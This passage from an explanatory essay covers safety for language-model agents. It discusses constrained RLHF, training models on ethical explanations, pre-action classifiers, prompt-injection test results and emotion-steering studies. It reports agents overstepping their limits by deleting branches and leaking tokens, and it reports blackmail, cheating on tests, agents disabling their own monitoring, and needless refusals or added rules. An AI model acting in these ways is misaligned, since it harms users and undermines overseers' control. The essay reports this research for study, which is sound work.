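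That trade-off persists in recent work with language-model agents. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could do one another favours that sometimes harmed an absent team. A penalty on such harm reduced the share of risky favours that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the rate at which agents granted favours from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the improvement came from helping less. Automatic checks that reported errors from an earlier edit seemed to help agents keep granting favours while choosing safer ways to do so. Such checks work well for broken code, which tests can detect, but the absent team would still have to report any harm the tests don't cover.

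## What carries over to AI agents built on language models?

An agent built on a language model acts by writing commands as text. Other software runs each command and returns the result to the model as more text. Such an agent has no body to injure, but its commands can do a lot of damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents in which agents deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning that the agent took initiative in a way the user didn't intend.

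For these agents, an internal safeguard is a disposition trained into the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. An external safeguard, such as a permission prompt, checks or blocks the agent's actions. Written instructions that the agent reads before it starts work fall in between, because they come from outside but work only as well as the model has learned to follow them, since nothing enforces them.

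### Training a model to avoid harm

Developers commonly train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness. The helpfulness comparisons trained the reward model. The harmfulness comparisons, together with a label of safe or unsafe for each answer, trained a cost model to score unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below. The language model then learned to maximise reward while keeping its expected cost under a limit, as *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes. This is a CMDP, and a Lagrange multiplier sets the weight of cost against reward. As with the parcel robot, the limit applies to an average,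 so it can still allow a rare disastrous answer.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) identifies a flaw in the cost model, which learns partly from comparisons. When two answers are both harmless, the model still has to give one a higher cost, and it scored some safe answers as unsafe. A language model trained on such scores could become needlessly cautious.

Unlike the Pong agents, which could learn only from numbers, a language model can also learn from explanations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) tested whether explanations help. Its scenarios gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar scenarios lowered the rate only to 15%. Training it on examples in which the AI was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons lowered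 the rate to about 3%.

The most efficient training data did not put the AI in a dilemma at all. Instead, a user faced the dilemma and asked for advice. Kutasov and colleagues produced these conversations in five steps:

1. They divided Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out Claude's intended values, into sections.
2. Claude wrote and revised a message from a user with a difficult ethical problem.
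3. Claude drafted an answer, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
4. Claude compared the draft with the relevant section and rewrote it to fit better.
5. The researchers trained the model on the finished conversations.

About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas, and lowered misbehaviour to about 1%. Without the rewriting in step 4, the rate was 19%. This is good evidence that the quality of the answers matters, but weaker evidence that the reasons caused the drop, since rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways.

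### Checking each action before it runs

The rules in *AgentSpec* (2025) have three parts: a trigger, a condition and an enforcement step. For example, if an agent is about to make a payment and the amount exceeds a threshold, the software asks the user to confirm. *ShieldAgent* (2025) uses a more elaborate check. It plans how to test an action against the relevant policy rules and stores successful checks as examples for later ones. Neither can guarantee safety the way the shield on the landing did, because nobody has a complete model of what a command might do on a company's computers.

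Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users to approve each risky command by default. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In August 2026 the company began replacing the requests with an automatic check for most subscribers. It works as follows:

1. The agent can read files, search them and edit those inside the project without a check, because these actions either change nothing or are easy to review afterwards.
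2. Most other actions go to a classifier, a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.
3. The classifier gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If it flags the action, it considers the case again and reasons it through.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a person takes over the decisions.

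Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions and 52 real cases of overreach. The quick answer alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. The full process blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions but missed 17% of the dangerous ones, though 52 cases are too few for a precise estimate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not approved overwriting the project's history.

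In a study of 1,053 paid testers, one approval request in the middle of a coding session contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests caught it only about 5% of the time. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, they had a problem like that of Brand's patients, since people learn to ignore warnings that are nearly always about something harmless.

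An external check also has to stay switched on. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### The same tasks with and without a check

Commercial models already have safety training, so comparing that training directly with external checks is hard. But researchers can run the same trained model with and without a check.

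Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to do this for 72 scenarios, each run ten times. In each scenario, something the agent read, such as a web page, contained planted instructions to do harm. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) gave four models 400 tasks that involved tools such as email and databases. Their software scored each proposed action before it ran and could send a blocked action back so the agent could revise its plan. The table shows how often the agent did something harmful.

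| Test | Model | Trained model alone | With an external check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | Recent Claude models, on average | 0.09% | 0% |
| Planted instructions | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Tool tasks | GPT-5.3 | 16.8% | 14.0% |
| Tool tasks | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.6% | 4.0% |
| Tool tasks | GPT-5.2 | 8.0% | 4.4% |
| Tool tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.0% | 6.0% |

The Claude models resisted nearly all the planted instructions without a check, so adding one could prevent few further attacks. OpenAI's check prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model was still more vulnerable with a check than the Claude models were without one. The test can't show how much of this resistance came from safety training and how much from general ability.

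In Verma and colleagues' study, the check lowered the average rate of unsafe actions from 10.6% to 7.1% and blocked about 2% of harmless actions. In system administration, the agents still acted unsafely in 16.5% of tasks, down from 21.5%. Verma and colleagues, who developed the software they tested, report that it did not reduce task completion, but the completion rate is about 70% in their text and 34% to 38% in their chart.

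Training can also make a simple check more effective. When Verma and colleagues checked only what the agent said, Claude Sonnet 4.6's unsafe actions fell from 8.0% to 2.4%, a better result than checking its actions. Claude rarely went ahead with something it had refused in words. The other three models' statements were poor predictors of their actions.

Other checks prevent harm but also prevent much useful work. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) found that some guards stopped most attacks largely by blocking or discouraging action, so the agent often failed at the user's legitimate task. Guards that helped the agent revise its plan did better.

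Written instructions can also make an agent perform worse. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave coding agents a 278-word file of rules. Three of the four agents worked about as well with the file as without it, but the fourth, Codex CLI, passed only 67.7% of hidden tests with the file, compared with 99.0% without it. Two of the rules conflicted. One required protection against repeated requests, and the other required the agent to do exactly what the task specified. Codex CLI added the protection, which the tests didn't account for.

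Dhuri also put a gate in front of a simulated online service to block forbidden requests. Agents attempted such requests in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate blocked them all. Without the gate, similar requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, though the service refused three of them. A scripting error left the gate on in every relevant run, both with the rules file and with no file, so Dhuri could not test whether the rules alone would have prevented any forbidden requests.

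Counting only completed harm can make an agent look safer than it is. In one set of tests in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), the model Llama 3.1 attempted a violation 82% of the time and succeeded 41% of the time, because the environment blocked the other attempts. Like the agent that trained behind a silent filter, Llama would have been much more dangerous without the environment's safeguards.

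### Unfamiliar situations

Training on a known failure can fix that failure without fixing similar ones. Kutasov and colleagues reduced misbehaviour on their test by training on scenarios close to it, but this did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader assessment. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and it then almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Training on conversations about users' dilemmas carried over better.

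Training on explanations before examples can help too. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values, then on examples of good behaviour. Models trained on the same examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents came first. Even so, developers have not solved the problem. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe four further kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud, in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*.

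Safety training can survive later training for other purposes. The Pong agent forgot what to avoid once it stopped seeing examples, but in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), agents kept 84% of their safety gains after further training to be helpful. The paper had predicted a much larger loss, because earlier studies of chatbots had found that even harmless additional training could erode safety.

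External checks also have trouble with unfamiliar cases. *OSGuard* (2026) tested DeAction, a guard introduced with a different set of computer tasks. DeAction judged 35.2% of explicitly unsafe actions correctly, compared with 57.1% for the same underlying model with ordinary instructions. *StepGuard* (2026) found that guards built to judge text were generally poor at judging agents' actions. One guard got better at judging whole sequences of actions but worse at judging single steps, which a guard must do to stop an action in time.

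Ambiguous permissions seem to be especially hard. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test that put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Anthropic's check missed 81% of the forbidden actions and blocked 19.8% of the permitted ones. Some of the forbidden actions never reached its classifier, probably because they were edits inside the project. The classifier missed 70.3% of those that should have reached it. This is a second-hand account of a test designed to be difficult, so the figures are weak evidence about everyday use.

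### Why a trained disposition is not much like pain

Pain changes the individual who feels it, but most language models do not keep learning while in use. If an agent wipes a database on Monday, its weights are the same on Tuesday, and it may well repeat the mistake. An agent whose action is blocked can read the reason and change course, but it usually loses that lesson when the session ends, unless the software saves a note.

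A trained disposition is therefore closer to an inherited reflex. A language model can decline to delete a database without having deleted one before, just as a baby can pull its hand away from something sharp without having been hurt before. The developer is the one who learns from real harm. Anthropic's staff record incidents and use them to test the classifier, and a later model may benefit, much as later generations inherit a reflex that natural selection has favored.

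In some ways, a language model is like a person with CIP. Its information about danger comes from what people have written, much as Steven Pete's first came from his parents. But Pete also learned from his own injuries how much force was too much, and a model with fixed weights can't learn that way. The agent's mistakes also mostly harm others, so even a perfect sense of damage to itself would miss most of the harm.

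*The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) describes an attempt to give a model something like Pavlovian fear. The researchers stored six memories, three frightening and three pleasant. Each memory combined a record of the setting with a pattern of internal activity linked to the emotion. They tested whether a similar setting would reactivate the emotion and change how the model continued a story. This comes closer to learning from experience, but nothing in the story could harm the model or anyone else.

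### Do fear and distress make a model more careful?

Language models have internal patterns that correspond to emotions. For Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about 171 emotions and recorded the internal activity typical of each. They could then add one of these patterns to the model's activity as it worked, a technique called steering.

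An early version of the model blackmailed someone in 22% of trials. Adding the "desperate" pattern raised this rate and the rate of cheating on impossible programming tasks, while adding "calm" lowered both. Reducing "nervous" made blackmail more common, so nervousness may restrain the model somewhat as fear restrains an animal. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found no sign of a lasting emotional state in the model's activity. The patterns mostly follow whatever emotion matters for the text at that moment, so unlike an animal's fear, they would not keep an agent cautious after a frightening experience.

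A pattern associated with pain had a more alarming effect. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found it in 25 models by comparing internal activity for sentences about pain with activity for sentences about fear, anger and other topics. The pattern responded to insults and other mistreatment of the model, but not to a user's suffering. They then steered one model, Qwen 2.5 32B, using this pattern and gave it a choice between turning on a lamp and deleting something. The table shows how often it chose deletion.

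| Pattern added | The user's photos | The model's own weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% |
| Random | 8% | 15% |
| Fear | 7% | 15% |
| Sadness | 10% | 36% |
| Pain | 83% | 88% |

Steering the model with a fear pattern had no more effect than steering it with a random one. Steering with a pain pattern made the model far more destructive, even towards itself, which is the opposite of what pain does in an animal. It also made the model less likely to press a button that was said to bring relief and carried no penalty. The model pressed it 56% of the time, compared with 86% without steering.

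The model may not have preferred harm itself. When Tagliabue and colleagues asked which option was better and which was worse, it named the harmful option as both better and worse on 52% of prompts. The steering was also artificial. In saved conversations where users insulted or dismissed the model, the pattern became active on its own, but the model did not delete the photos in any of 560 choices.

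*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) repeated the test with the photos and the lamp. The model deleted the photos in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain pattern and 16% to 29% with the sadness pattern. When asked whether anything had changed, the model never named pain in 2,880 trials. Yet a simple classifier could tell pain from sadness in the model's internal activity with at least 98% accuracy.

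Results from other studies are mixed. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) reports that unsafe output was 52.7% less likely in a moderately negative state than in a neutral one. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), adding fear made Llama refuse more requests, but so did adding other emotions. Designers therefore can't assume that an unpleasant state will make a model careful, or that a pattern labelled "pain" will function like pain.

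These patterns may not be emotions. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that they influence what Claude writes but do not reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, as emotions do in animals.

Such a pattern could still be a useful warning to someone monitoring the model. Anthropic suggests measuring patterns such as desperation while a model works and examining its output more closely when they rise sharply. Ferrara's results suggest that this would work better than asking the model how it feels. The self-driving car that called for an expert when its fear score rose worked similarly, though its designers had built that score to predict danger.
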